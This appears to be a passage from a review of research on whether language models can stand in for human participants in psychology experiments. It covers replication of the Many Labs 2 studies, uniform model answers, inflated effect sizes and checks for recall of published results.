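| Recall | Stronger for famous studies | Survives light rewording, fades with new content | Absent | Appear if the original is better known than the failure |
| Shared intuition | Similar if equally plausible | Survives if the underlying idea is the same | Present | Appear if they sound plausible |
| Guessing the hypothesis | Depends on how obvious the purpose is | Fades when the purpose is disguised | Present | Appear if the expected answer is easy to guess |
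| Unstated differences | Similar | Changes when the prompt supplies missing details | Present | May appear, or may reverse |

Learning that a finding failed to replicate would mainly make a model less likely to reproduce it from recall. This effect should be largest for famous failures and absent for failures reported after the model's training cutoff. A model whose cutoff falls between the original study and the failed replication is therefore especially useful, because it can have learned the published effect but not that it failed to replicate.

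A model can't recall the results of a study published after its training cutoff, unless a draft was online before then, but a false finding could still get into its answers by the other three routes. Matching the results of such studies is therefore weaker evidence of human-like behaviour than it seems. A model could match a new false finding because the result that seemed plausible to the researchers is also a likely answer for the model.

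New scenarios can also produce results that recall of a stored figure does not explain. Bose tested the framing effect, in which people prefer a safe option when a choice is described in terms of gains and a gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. As with conformity, GPT-OSS-120b showed the effect only when the prompt named it, but the framing effect was larger for invented scenarios than for the textbook one. If the model had been repeating the textbook result, the textbook scenario should have produced the larger effect. More likely, the model used the label to work out what sort of answer to give, or it had learned a general rule about how framing experiments turn out.

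*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that researchers rarely check whether their prompts overlap with a model's training data. It cites a count by Anthis and colleagues in which only one of 53 studies had compared models with people on new scenarios. Where any of the other 52 studies reported a match between a model and people, the model may have been recalling published material.

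## The Many Labs 2 items put to GPT-3.5

Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the 14 Many Labs 2 studies that work as plain text. Five of the studies' findings, including the kiss effect, had failed to replicate in people, so the experiment is a small but direct test of what a model does when a published result conflicts with later human data. They posted the paper as a preprint in 2023, and a psychology journal published it in 2024.

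### The design

Park and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data and based their analyses on those of Many Labs 2. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 at its default temperature of 1.0. They ran studies with two conditions 520 times per condition, and studies in which everyone answers the same questions 1,020 or 1,030 times. After discarding incomplete and invalid replies, they had 14,276 runs.

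The prompt for the kiss study instructed the model to answer a survey question by replacing a blank with one capital letter, A for the kiss or B for the $50. It did not describe a participant or instruct the model to answer as a person would, so the answers may show the model's default reply rather than its best imitation of people.

### The eight studies they could analyse

The planned analysis worked for eight of the 14 studies. In the table, a positive number means an effect in the direction of the original finding. The numbers are Cohen's d except where marked q, a measure of the difference between two correlations.

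| Published finding | Original | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading that nature is orderly, not random, makes people keener to pursue a goal | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 (not significant) | Many Labs 2 |
| People trust others less when the text calls them "consumers" | 0.87 | 0.12 | −0.11 (not significant) | Neither |
| People think a director encourages kissing more intentionally when the couples are gay | q = 0.70 | −0.02 | −0.58 | Neither |
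| People who would pay a traffic fine expect more others to pay it | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 | Both |
| People think a teacher is more likely to call on a student who hasn't prepared | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 | Neither |
| An expensive scarf seems a more generous gift than a cheap coat, though the coat costs more | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 | Both |
| Asking about someone's relationship first ties that answer more closely to their overall life satisfaction | q = 0.48 | q = −0.07 | q = −0.06 (not significant) | Neither |
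| People both award and deny custody more often to a parent with extreme traits | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 | Original |

Two of the effect sizes here have the opposite sign from those Park and colleagues print. They give 0.11 for the "consumers" study, but the model's average trust was slightly higher for "consumers" (3.40) than for "individuals" (3.34), the reverse of the original finding. Their 0.06 for life satisfaction should also be negative. Neither effect was significant, so the verdicts stay the same, but the printed 0.11 wrongly suggests that the model closely matched the 0.12 found in people.

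Four of the eight findings had failed in Many Labs 2: those about goals, gay kissing, life satisfaction and custody.

On goals, the model gave a null result, as people in the replication did. Its average willingness to pursue a goal was 6.18 after the passage about order and 6.09 after the passage about randomness. A model whose answers didn't depend on the passage would also give a null result, so this is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 captured anything about people.

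On the gay kissing item, the model rated the director's action as clearly less intentional when the couples were gay (4.45 against 5.59), the opposite of the expected direction, while people in Many Labs 2 gave almost identical ratings (3.48 and 3.51). The original claim, though, was that people who are easily disgusted would see more intention in the gay version. Many Labs 2 found such a difference, but it was tiny (q = 0.05, against 0.70 originally), and Park and colleagues count the finding as failed. In the model's responses, greater disgust went with slightly less perceived intention in the gay version.

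The effect of question order on GPT-3.5's life satisfaction answers was small and not significant, but the answers don't resemble those of any human sample in the comparison. Among people in Many Labs 2, satisfaction with a relationship correlated positively with satisfaction with life as a whole, at 0.38 and 0.44 in the two question orders. In the model the correlations were −0.49 and −0.45, so higher relationship satisfaction tended to go with lower life satisfaction.

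Of the findings that failed to replicate, GPT-3.5 reproduced only the one about custody. Participants read about an average parent and a parent with strong good and bad points. Some chose which parent should get custody, and others chose which should be denied it. If participants treated the questions as opposites, the percentages choosing the extreme parent would add up to 100. They added up to 119 in the original study and 93 in Many Labs 2. For GPT-3.5 they added up to 196, because it awarded the extreme parent custody in 96% of runs and denied it in 100%.

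The model may have learned the published result. But a model would also score 200 if it named the same parent whichever question it got, either because of that parent's position in the list or because that parent had more striking details. Park and colleagues did not reverse the options for this study, so their data can't separate these explanations from recall.

### Why the two percentages are equal

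GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the eight original results and three of the eight Many Labs 2 results (37.5% each). Many Labs 2 had reproduced four of the same eight originals. The equal percentages do not necessarily show that the model followed the literature and the replications equally well.

The traffic fine and scarf studies count towards both percentages because their original and replication results agree. Only the four findings that failed to replicate can distinguish agreement with the original from agreement with Many Labs 2. On those four, the model agreed with the original once, with Many Labs 2 once, and with neither twice.

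Three matches out of eight is also about what guessing would produce. Each study could show a significant effect in the original direction, a significant effect in the opposite direction, or no significant effect, so picking an outcome at random for each would give 2.7 matches on average. With only eight studies, the 95% confidence interval around the 37.5% match rate runs from roughly 9% to 76%.

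### The correct-answer effect

In the remaining six studies, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in nearly every run to a question the analysis depended on. Park and colleagues called this the *correct-answer effect*, because the model answered as if a question about politics or morals had one right answer. Their cut-off was 99% of runs, which they acknowledge is arbitrary.

Nine such answers appeared across the six studies. The table gives eight of them and the result of reversing the order of the options. The ninth was to the question about how much praise the chairman deserves, where the answers flipped from "a lot" to "none".

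| Answer | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes itself as conservative | 23% | over 99% | 0% |
| Prefers a certain kiss to a certain $50 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers a 1% chance of the kiss | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Accepts pushing a man in front of a train to save five | 17% | 0% | under 1% |
| Would let a supermarket use film of them in an advertisement | 54% | over 99% | 92% |
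| Would travel to save money on a cheap item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Would travel to save the same amount on an expensive item | 32% | 100% | over 99% |
| Gives the chairman the most blame for harm | 49% | 100% | 94% |

A statistical test compares the difference between conditions with the variation in the answers. If the answers do not vary, there is nothing to compare it with. In the kiss study, all 520 runs in each condition chose the kiss, so the chi-squared formula gives

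χ² = 1040 × (520 × 0 − 520 × 0)² / (520 × 520 × 1040 × 0) = 0 / 0

which has no value. Cohen's d has no value either.

Identical answers in both conditions don't show that the conditions have equal effects. Suppose the model's probability of choosing the kiss was 99.9% in one condition and 99.999% in the other. The odds in favour of the kiss would be about a hundred times higher in the second condition, yet the model would probably choose the kiss in all 520 runs of each. Saynova and colleagues later treated cases with no variation as failed replications. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's choice of the kiss in all 1,040 runs would misleadingly count as agreement with Many Labs 2.

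In two of the studies, GPT-3.5's answers varied too little on the question that sorts participants into groups. The supermarket study tests whether people who would sign a release for the film expect more others to sign than refusers do. GPT-3.5 produced 1,027 signers and three refusers, too few for the planned comparison. The moral foundations study compares liberals with conservatives, and GPT-3.5 produced no liberals.

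In the train study, a milder case, GPT-3.5 accepted diverting the train in 36% of runs and never accepted pushing the man. This is a clear difference in the same direction as the human result, as Park and colleagues recognise. But Many Labs 2 calculated the study's effect size from an odds ratio, which becomes infinite when one condition has no yes answers. The 37.5% figure therefore leaves out a study in which the model broadly agreed with people.

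The answers may have been uniform because the prompts described no participants. Park and colleagues tested this on the question about pushing the man. They told the model to respond as a person with a random combination of gender, age, religion, ethnicity and education, and collected 982 answers covering 384 combinations. The model called the push impermissible in all 982. They tested only this question, on which most people agree, so describing a participant might still affect the answers where opinion is more evenly split.

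### Reversing the answer options

Park and colleagues considered an answer robust if the model still gave it in at least 90% of runs with the options reversed. Six of the nine answers met this threshold. A tendency to pick the first or last letter therefore does not explain all the uniform answers, though it seems to explain some.

The model's result in the kiss study depended heavily on the order of the options. With the money listed first, the model still took the certain kiss every time but took the 1% chance of a kiss in only 54% of runs. A researcher who happened to use that order would have reported an effect of 46 percentage points in the opposite direction to the 2001 study. Many Labs 2 also found a reversal, of four points, so the model's result would count as a match by the usual criterion.

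The largest change came in the study of moral foundations, which asks people their politics and then has them rate how much 15 considerations matter to whether something is right or wrong. The considerations are grouped into harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Conservatives usually give the last three more weight than liberals do. GPT-3.5 almost always chose the last option on the political scale. It chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs when the scale ran from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative", and "strongly liberal" in 99.3% when the scale was reversed.

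GPT-3.5's moral ratings barely differed between self-described conservatives and self-described liberals, who averaged 2.88 and 2.78 across loyalty, authority and purity. In a large earlier survey of people, the corresponding averages were 2.91 and 1.79. Park and colleagues also compared the model's full set of ratings with those of several human political groups, using three measures of distance. On all three, even the model's self-described liberals were closer to human conservatives than to human liberals, and on two they were closest to human moderates.

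Park and colleagues call these foundations right-leaning. That describes the distances accurately, but the lean comes from GPT-3.5's high ratings for authority and purity. The model rated fairness higher than human liberals do and gave loyalty about as little weight as they do. Park and colleagues note that it may simply have agreed that most of the things it was asked about matter.

GPT-3.5's conservative lean does not seem to have lasted in newer models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared newer models with a representative sample of American adults and found that most gave more weight to liberal moral foundations, and less to conservative ones, than the adults did. The study used few questions and few answers per model, and it describes its conclusions as preliminary.

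### Do newer models still answer this way?

The extreme form of the effect has become less common on these items. Saynova and colleagues could calculate an effect for every item on which GPT-4o gave usable answers at a temperature of 1.0, the same setting at which six studies were unusable with GPT-3.5. At 0.1, they could not calculate an effect for five items. Some answers at 1.0 still varied very little, and researchers studying other questions have found a narrow range of answers in almost every model tested.

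Moral questions are among those that lose the most variation. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), researchers simulated answers to the World Values Survey for Singapore. The simulated answers kept only about 24% of the standard deviation found in people, and those about serious moral transgressions were often nearly uniform. Answers about homosexuality were an exception, keeping up to 70% of the human variation. The researchers suggest that the models treat it as a disputed issue in Singapore. If so, a model's answers may vary most on questions that its training text presents as controversial, even if people differ more on others.

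A close match on averages can hide how little a model's answers vary. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 19 configurations of 12 models about patients who had damaged their own health. The models rated such patients' responsibility for their behaviour at 4.43 out of 5 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. But individual models often gave the same answer in more than half of their runs. Much of the spread in a pooled sample like this one comes from differences between models, and a researcher who used only one model would lose it.

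Describing the participants in more detail helps, but models then come closer to giving one answer for each type of person, where GPT-3.5 gave one answer for everybody. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated participants, each from the survey profile of a real European, and put 15 attitude questions to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Real people with matching profiles disagree a great deal, but when the same prompts were repeated, the models' answers varied only 12% as much. The profile also accounted for two to three times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found much the same with GPT-4.1, whose answers hardly varied when every run used the same description.

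Park and colleagues could not tell whether the uniform answers came from the training text, from later fine-tuning or from changes that OpenAI made to the model's inputs and outputs. Later evidence suggests that fine-tuning is partly responsible. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) compared five pairs of small open models. One model in each pair had extra training on human or AI ratings of its answers. In one task, each simulated person chose a colour for each of 199 words twice, so that the researchers could separate a person's inconsistency from disagreement between people. No model's answers were nearly as diverse as those of humans, and the models with the extra training were generally less diverse than those without it.

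But removing safety training does not reliably restore the variation. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), removing it raised the ratio of model to human variance from 0.85 to 0.90 in one model and lowered it from 0.67 to 0.45 in another. Conventional statistical models given the same prediction task also gave answers that varied too little. Any method that predicts a person's answer from a few facts will tend towards the typical answer, so some of the lost variation probably has nothing to do with how developers train chatbots.

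Raising the temperature to correct for too little variation in answers has had mixed results. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reran nine laboratory experiments on a Qwen model at temperatures up to 4.0. Higher settings widened the spread, and in one experiment the model matched the human test results only after the increase. In *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), changing the temperature did not correct the lack of variation for several GPT configurations, including GPT-5.4-mini. Without added evidence in the prompt, the standard deviation of their answers stayed below half the human figure. Most of these tests used small or mid-priced models, so it is unclear how the largest current systems behave.

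In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models came much closer to the spread of human answers when they estimated what share of a group would choose each option than when they gave one answer at a time. On World Values Survey questions, the gap from the human distribution was about 0.04 for the estimates and between 0.23 and 0.38 for single answers, where zero means identical distributions. However, the estimates are forecasts, so they are more likely to be influenced by recall of published results.

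## Models find effects where people show none

Uniform answers also distort the effects researchers calculate from them. When a model's answers vary less than people's, an effect too small to be significant in a human sample can be significant in a simulated one.

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran 156 published experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The models reproduced about three-quarters of the published main effects, but they produced a significant effect in most cases where the human study had found none.

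### The 156 experiments

Cui and colleagues searched three management journals and two psychology journals for experiments published between 2015 and 2024 that used written scenarios. They drew ten articles at random from each journal and replaced any they could not use. The 50 articles contained 70 management studies and 86 psychology studies.

They excluded studies that relied on participants' own experiences, physiological measurements, group interaction or repeated sessions. They also excluded priming studies, because they doubted that a model could take part in them. Priming accounts for many of the findings that failed to replicate, so the remaining effects would probably replicate more often than average in people too.

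In each prompt, Cui and colleagues told the model to imagine being a person invited to take part in an experiment and gave it the scenario and questions for one condition. The number of runs matched the number of people in the original study. They also tried Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Large but dropped them because these models often returned incomplete or irrelevant answers.

Before collecting data, the team checked whether GPT-4 detected the manipulation (the detail that differs between conditions). If it did not, they rewrote the prompt to make that detail stand out. They did this for 55 of the 156 studies (35.3%), and they compare it to emphasising key information for human participants.

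A more prominent manipulation makes an effect more likely, whether or not people would show it. Cui and colleagues point out that the adapted studies did no better than the rest, with GPT-4 reproducing 68.3% of their main effects compared with 75.5% elsewhere. But GPT-4 had at first missed the manipulation in the adapted studies, so without the changes its rate there might have been far below 68.3%. It would be more informative to check whether the adapted prompts produced more effects where people had shown none.

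### What the models reproduced and what they added

A *main effect* is the average difference that one factor makes. An *interaction* occurs when that difference depends on a second factor. For example, a warning might change novices' answers but not experts'. Cui and colleagues counted a published effect as reproduced if the model's effect was significant and in the same direction.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
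|---|---|---|---|
| Significant main effects reproduced | 72.7% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| Significant interactions reproduced | 45.7% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Main effect found where the human study found none | 67.8% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| Interaction found where the human study found none | 51.9% | 80.4% | 79.5% |
| Average main effect, as a multiple of the human one | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The averages in the last row are on the Fisher z scale, a transformation of the correlation coefficient. The two rows on null results include effects in either direction.

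The human studies had found no significant result for about 184 of the main effects tested on GPT-4, and the model produced a significant result for about 125 of these (68%). The paper's overall rates imply that when people had shown a significant effect, GPT-4 showed one, in either direction, about 85% of the time. Because the two rates are close, a significant result from GPT-4 was only weak evidence that the human study had found one.

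*Nature Computational Science* published the study in August 2025. Tsinghua University's account of the journal version, *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, gives the same ranges of 73% to 81% for reproduced main effects and 68% to 83% for effects that people had not shown. In an earlier version, which covered 154 experiments, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects and 47% of interactions. Some later work, such as *The AI interviewer*, still cites the earlier figures.

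The business school's announcement (Tsinghua SEM, 2025) illustrates the result with an experiment on rewards and motivation. If the experiment found that rewards increase people's motivation, the models had a better than 70% chance of reaching the same conclusion. The announcement doesn't mention that if the experiment had found no difference, the models would probably have shown an effect anyway.

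### Why the effects grow

Suppose the difference between a model's two means is g times the human difference, and its standard deviation is s times the human one. Then

d(model) = (g / s) × d(human)

The effect grows if g rises, if s falls, or both. For example, imagine two groups of 50 people who rate the fairness of a decision from 1 to 7. Their means are 4.0 and 4.4 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so d = 0.25. The usual test statistic for two equal groups of n people is

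t = d × √(n / 2)

which here gives 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. The result needs to reach about 1.98 to be significant, so the study reports a null result.

Now suppose a model gives the same two means, but its standard deviation is 0.8. Then d = 0.5 and t = 2.5, so the effect is significant, unlike in the human study, even though the means are identical. Doubling the difference between the means while keeping the human standard deviation also gives d = 0.5. Making both changes gives d = 1.0 and t = 5.

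Cui and colleagues found that for GPT-4, the difference between the means was on average 147.3% larger than in people, and the standard deviation was 44.8% smaller. In the example, the difference would grow from 0.4 to 0.99 and the standard deviation would fall from 1.6 to 0.88, so d would rise from 0.25 to 1.12. The larger difference alone would multiply d by 2.5, and the smaller standard deviation alone by 1.8.

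The other two models followed the same pattern. The difference between means grew by 271.0% for Claude and 234.4% for DeepSeek, while their standard deviations fell by 51.8% and 44.2%. In all three models, the larger difference between means increased the effect size more than the smaller standard deviation did.

These averages do not combine exactly. Multiplying GPT-4's two figures gives a 4.5-fold increase in d, but the average effects in the table are only 1.9 times as large. When the human difference is tiny, the percentage increase can be huge, which raises the first average. The table also counts effects in the wrong direction as negative, which lowers its averages.

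Other researchers have found the same inflation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) notes that Hewitt and colleagues had to scale down a model's predictions, even though they found that it predicted experimental results well. Models reproduce the relative sizes of effects somewhat better. In Cui and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between human and model effects was about 0.5 for each model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that some researchers therefore propose using simulations only to rank treatments, but it warns that such rankings are coarser than they look.

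### Cleaner measurement or false positives?

Cui and colleagues offer two explanations for the effects that only the models showed. People get tired and distracted, so human studies may miss small but real effects that show up in a model's more consistent answers. Alternatively, the effects may be false positives.

These effects can't be explained as chance false positives, because chance makes only about 5% of tests significant when there is no effect, far below 68% to 83%. Most of them would presumably appear again if someone reran the same prompts. They are real differences in the models' answers, and the dispute is about whether people's answers differ in the same way.

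Some of these effects probably do exist in people. A null result from a small human study is weak evidence that there is no effect, and researchers usually test effects they have some reason to expect. But cleaner measurement doesn't easily explain the size of the change.

Random noise widens the spread of people's answers but doesn't, on average, move the two means closer together. Removing it should shrink the standard deviation and not change the difference between the means, but GPT-4's difference more than doubled.

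Inattention is a better candidate, since people who ignore the scenario will answer alike in both conditions. If a share q of the participants does this, then

observed difference = (1 − q) × difference among attentive people

Inattention could explain GPT-4's 2.47-fold increase only if about 60% of participants had ignored the scenarios (q = 1 − 1/2.47 ≈ 0.60). For Claude, q would have to be 0.73. These values are probably too high, because effects that were tiny in people may have inflated the average increase. Still, it is hard to believe that most participants were inattentive in studies where 73% of the main effects were significant.

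Some of the spread in human answers also comes from real disagreement rather than noise. Ning Li, one of the three researchers, told Tsinghua University that human experiments are noisy, while a model stays essentially the same however often researchers call it. Li's second point weakens the first, because the small spread in a model's answers may show only that a single respondent is consistent.

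GPT-4's confidence interval was narrower than the human one for 76.1% of effects, which Cui and colleagues mention as further evidence of cleaner data. But the intervals were narrower mostly because GPT-4's effects were larger. The study expressed effects as correlations and matched the sample sizes, and with a fixed sample size, the standard interval for a correlation narrows as the correlation moves away from zero. With 200 participants, the interval is about 0.26 wide for a correlation of 0.25 and about 0.21 wide for a correlation of 0.50. The intervals would be just as narrow if the extra size were spurious.

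The team also tested whether temperature was responsible by rerunning 64 effects on GPT-4 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. The average correlation barely changed (0.172, 0.154 and 0.161), which is surprising because lower temperatures should raise the effect size. The 64 effects came from studies with at least one borderline result, so they may not be typical.

A better test uses human samples large enough that noise matters little. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) uses an experiment in which 59,508 people from 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Li and Ji gave each participant's profile to three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and asked for that person's answers. They also fitted two conventional regression models to the human data.

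The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions, with an average error of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on average, twice the error of the regressions. These effects are unstandardized differences between means, so a narrow spread of answers cannot have inflated them.

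Li and Ji then chose the prompt that best matched individual answers in the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. With that prompt, the error in the treatment effect grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude, the error on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

They also found that believing in climate change and acting on it were only weakly correlated among people (0.11) but more strongly correlated in GPT-4o-mini's answers (0.39), even though the prompts asked about belief and action separately. Distraction does not easily explain this difference. People often do little about their beliefs, but a model that infers actions from beliefs will show an effect on behaviour whenever a message changes the simulated opinions.

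Only repeating the null studies on large human samples would show what share of the effects in Cui and colleagues' study are absent in people. Even so, cleaner measurement cannot account for most of the growth in effect size, and Li and Ji's results show that models can get the difference itself badly wrong.

### Success against the original studies

Cui and colleagues compared the models with the original studies without repeating any of the experiments on people. If a published effect was false, this comparison counted a model as successful for reproducing it and as unsuccessful for showing no effect, even though new participants would also have shown none.

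A perfect substitute for people would therefore reproduce well below 100% of published effects. Suppose new human samples would reproduce 55 of 100 published effects, about the share of claims that replicated in the large *Nature* project. If a model reproduced 76, at least 21 of those would be errors, because the new human samples would not show them.

New human samples might reproduce more than the assumed 55% of these effects, because the experiments are recent, use written scenarios, and exclude priming. Cui and colleagues also counted over four main effects per study, while replication projects often test only one or a few central claims. Nobody has measured the human replication rate for this set, but if it is 76%, the model's score would be unremarkable.

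Yeykelis and colleagues overlook this problem when they interpret their 76% success rate. They compare it with projects in which human samples reproduced 39% of psychology studies, six of ten operations management experiments and two of ten sensory marketing studies. They conclude that AI personas do at least as well as human replications and perhaps better. But a replication should fail if the original effect was false, so reproducing more published effects is better only if those effects are real.

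Cui and colleagues recognise that some mismatches may reflect faults in the original studies. GPT-4 reproduced 64.3% of main effects from management journals and 79.1% from psychology journals, and they suggest that the management findings may be more counterintuitive or more affected by publication bias. For the other two models, the differences were smaller and not significant, so this is limited evidence that GPT-4 was less likely to reproduce weak findings.

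Models score much lower when researchers compare them with replications instead of the original studies. In *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier report pilot results on studies from Many Labs 2. The models agreed with the replication in 37.5% of studies when each run had its own demographic and psychological profile, and in 7.7% without profiles. For findings that had failed to replicate in people, they agreed in 14.3% of cases with profiles and in none without. Judging by the percentages, the pilot covered only about 16 studies, so the results are imprecise, but they don't support the idea that models that match original findings will also match new human data.

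### Had the models already learned the results?

Cui and colleagues checked for contamination by testing whether the models did better on older studies, open-access articles and highly cited papers, as they should if they were repeating published results from their training data.

| Main effects reproduced | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 / after | 75.0% / 68.2% | 81.1% / 79.6% | 76.9% / 74.6% |
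| Open access / paywalled | 73.5% / 65.1% | 80.0% / 86.0% | 77.1% / 67.5% |
| Highly cited / less cited | 72.1% / 73.4% | 79.1% / 82.2% | 74.4% / 78.1% |

None of the differences is significant. All three models did slightly better on less cited papers. This counts against recall as the main source of the high success rates, because with recall, citations at least should have made a visible difference in the other direction.

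Smaller contributions remain possible. GPT-4's drop of 6.8 points for newer studies had a p-value of .123, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 15 points, and a 15-point drop would matter a great deal. The year 2022 is also a poor dividing line for the other two models, which Anthropic and DeepSeek released in 2024, because their training data may have included papers from both periods. Paywalls don't hide much either, because abstracts are free to read and usually state the main result.

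Yeykelis and colleagues checked for memorisation more directly. For five of their 14 articles, they showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet a verbatim passage and three slightly changed versions, and asked which was the original, using ten simulated participants per article. For each of four articles, all ten participants picked the same wrong version. For the fifth, three of ten were right. The model had probably not memorised the wording of these passages, though it could have learned the findings from a summary.

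The effects that appeared only in the models are better evidence against recall than any of these comparisons. A model recalling a study's results should reproduce the null results as well as the significant ones, so it would show fewer of these extra effects, unless it had learned only the headline findings.

The pattern fits more easily with the model guessing the hypothesis, with shared intuition, or with unstated differences between conditions, and the contamination checks do not test any of these. It would help to know the direction of the extra effects. If the model was guessing the hypothesis, most of them should have gone the way the researchers predicted, while unstated differences could push the answers either way.

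### Race, gender and ethics

GPT-4 did much worse on studies of race and gender than on other studies. For each topic, the table gives the share of main effects that each model reproduced in studies involving that topic, followed by the share in all other studies.

| Topic | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 41.5% / 76.8% | 77.8% / 81.0% | 66.0% / 77.7% |
| Gender | 57.8% / 74.3% | 75.0% / 81.1% | 60.9% / 77.1% |

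Only GPT-4's differences are significant, though DeepSeek's are close to significant. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers have trained the models to avoid answers that might seem prejudiced. Ning Li adds that the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the prompt told them to ignore social norms.

If that is right, a missing effect on these topics is weak evidence about the original finding. For example, people in a study might rate the same job application lower when the name suggests a particular ethnic group. A model trained to treat the names equally would show no effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the discrimination was not real. The original studies of race could also be less reliable than the others, but then Claude should have reproduced them as poorly as GPT-4 did.

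The detailed results do not show a significantly lower success rate for studies with ethical content, although the abstract also lists ethics among the topics that had one. Claude reproduced 76.6% of effects in these studies and 82.7% of the rest, a difference that was not significant (p = .125), and a regression for GPT-4 showed no drop.

Cui and colleagues found that for 1% to 2.5% of effects, every simulated participant gave the same answer. With GPT-4, this happened mainly in ethical scenarios. The researchers excluded these cases because they could not calculate an effect size, so GPT-4's success rate on ethical topics leaves out some of the questions on which its answers least resembled those of a group of people.

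### Marketing messages and news headlines

Yeykelis and colleagues also tested null results, and in their headline figure they count a null result as a success if it was also null with the model. Across main effects and interactions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced 75 of 102 significant findings. Of the 31 findings that were not significant in people, 16 were significant with the model and 15 were not.

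That is 52%, compared with 79.5% for main effects with the same model in Cui and colleagues' study. With only 31 findings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 68%. The rate may be lower partly because Yeykelis and colleagues gave their simulated participants detailed profiles, which could have made the answers more varied, but the two projects also used different kinds of study.

Claude reproduced strong findings more often than weak ones. It reproduced 54 of 65 findings with an original p-value below .001, and 21 of 37 with a p-value between .001 and .05. This would happen if the model reproduced real effects more often than false ones, since a result that barely reaches significance is more likely to be false. It would also happen if strong effects tend to be more obvious.

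Yeykelis and colleagues then made 20 changes to one experiment, in which people preferred a camera if its maker had developed it with a university. The preference remained when they changed how the study recruited people. It disappeared for simulated participants aged 18 to 22, for those aged 65 to 80 and for those from the rural Deep South. The researchers suggest reasons, such as older people worrying that they could not operate a complex camera. But they had no human data for these groups, and people can think of a reason for almost any pattern. Some of these differences could be absent in real people, like the other effects that appeared only in the simulations.

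However, models do not always inflate effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headlines, while others also saw a label with an AI system's verdict, such as "Unverified" or "Accurate". The labels raised people's ratings slightly.

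The researchers measured the effect with partial eta squared, the share of variation that a treatment accounts for after excluding the variation explained by other factors in the analysis. It was .003 in people, .002 in GPT-5.2, .001 in Google's Gemma 2 and .168 in Llama 3.2. For two equal groups, .003 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.11 and .168 to about 0.90. The effect had the same direction in all three models as in people, so a test of direction alone would have counted Llama as a match too.

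People rated headlines that favoured their own political side about 0.50 points higher than those that favoured the other side. The difference was 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma and roughly zero for Llama, which missed this effect but greatly exaggerated another.

GPT-5.2 is much newer and presumably far larger than the other two models, which have about 9 billion and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its close match to the human results suggests that stronger models may estimate effects better, but this evidence comes from a single experiment with one prompt format. The labels also affected people, so the experiment could not show whether GPT-5.2 would produce an effect where people show none.

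## Do models reproduce the findings that failed?

The 14 Many Labs 2 items that GPT-3.5 answered include five findings that failed to replicate in people. Saynova and colleagues gave all 14 to GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The small models rarely reproduced the five failed findings. GPT-4o reproduced them almost as often as it reproduced the nine that had replicated.

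Saynova and colleagues wanted a screening tool. If models show an effect mainly when people do, a researcher could run a published study on a model first and pay for human participants only where the result looks doubtful. This requires only that the model's effect be significant and in the original direction for real findings and not for the others, so the model's answers don't have to be distributed like people's.

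The researchers generated 1,000 answers for each experimental setup and repeated this at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, plus 1.5 for the open models. GPT-4o received all of a study's questions at once. The smaller models were worse at following instructions, so they received one question at a time, with their earlier answers added to the prompt. If 20% or more of the requested answers weren't valid options, the researchers dropped the study for that model and temperature. With samples this large, a d of about 0.09 is statistically significant, so the test can detect effects far smaller than the original studies could.

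### What the scores measure

Saynova and colleagues treated each model as a classifier that labels a finding "replicable" when it reproduces it. They compared these labels with the results of Many Labs 2, using three standard scores:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of findings that replicated in people and that the model reproduced. FP is the number that failed to replicate in people but that the model reproduced. FN is the number that replicated in people but that the model did not reproduce. Precision is the share of the findings the model reproduced that also replicated in people, and recall is the share of the findings replicated in people that the model reproduced. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

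The first four rows of the table show the settings used for the scores in the paper's abstract. The last column gives the F1 score for labeling every study replicable, without using the model.

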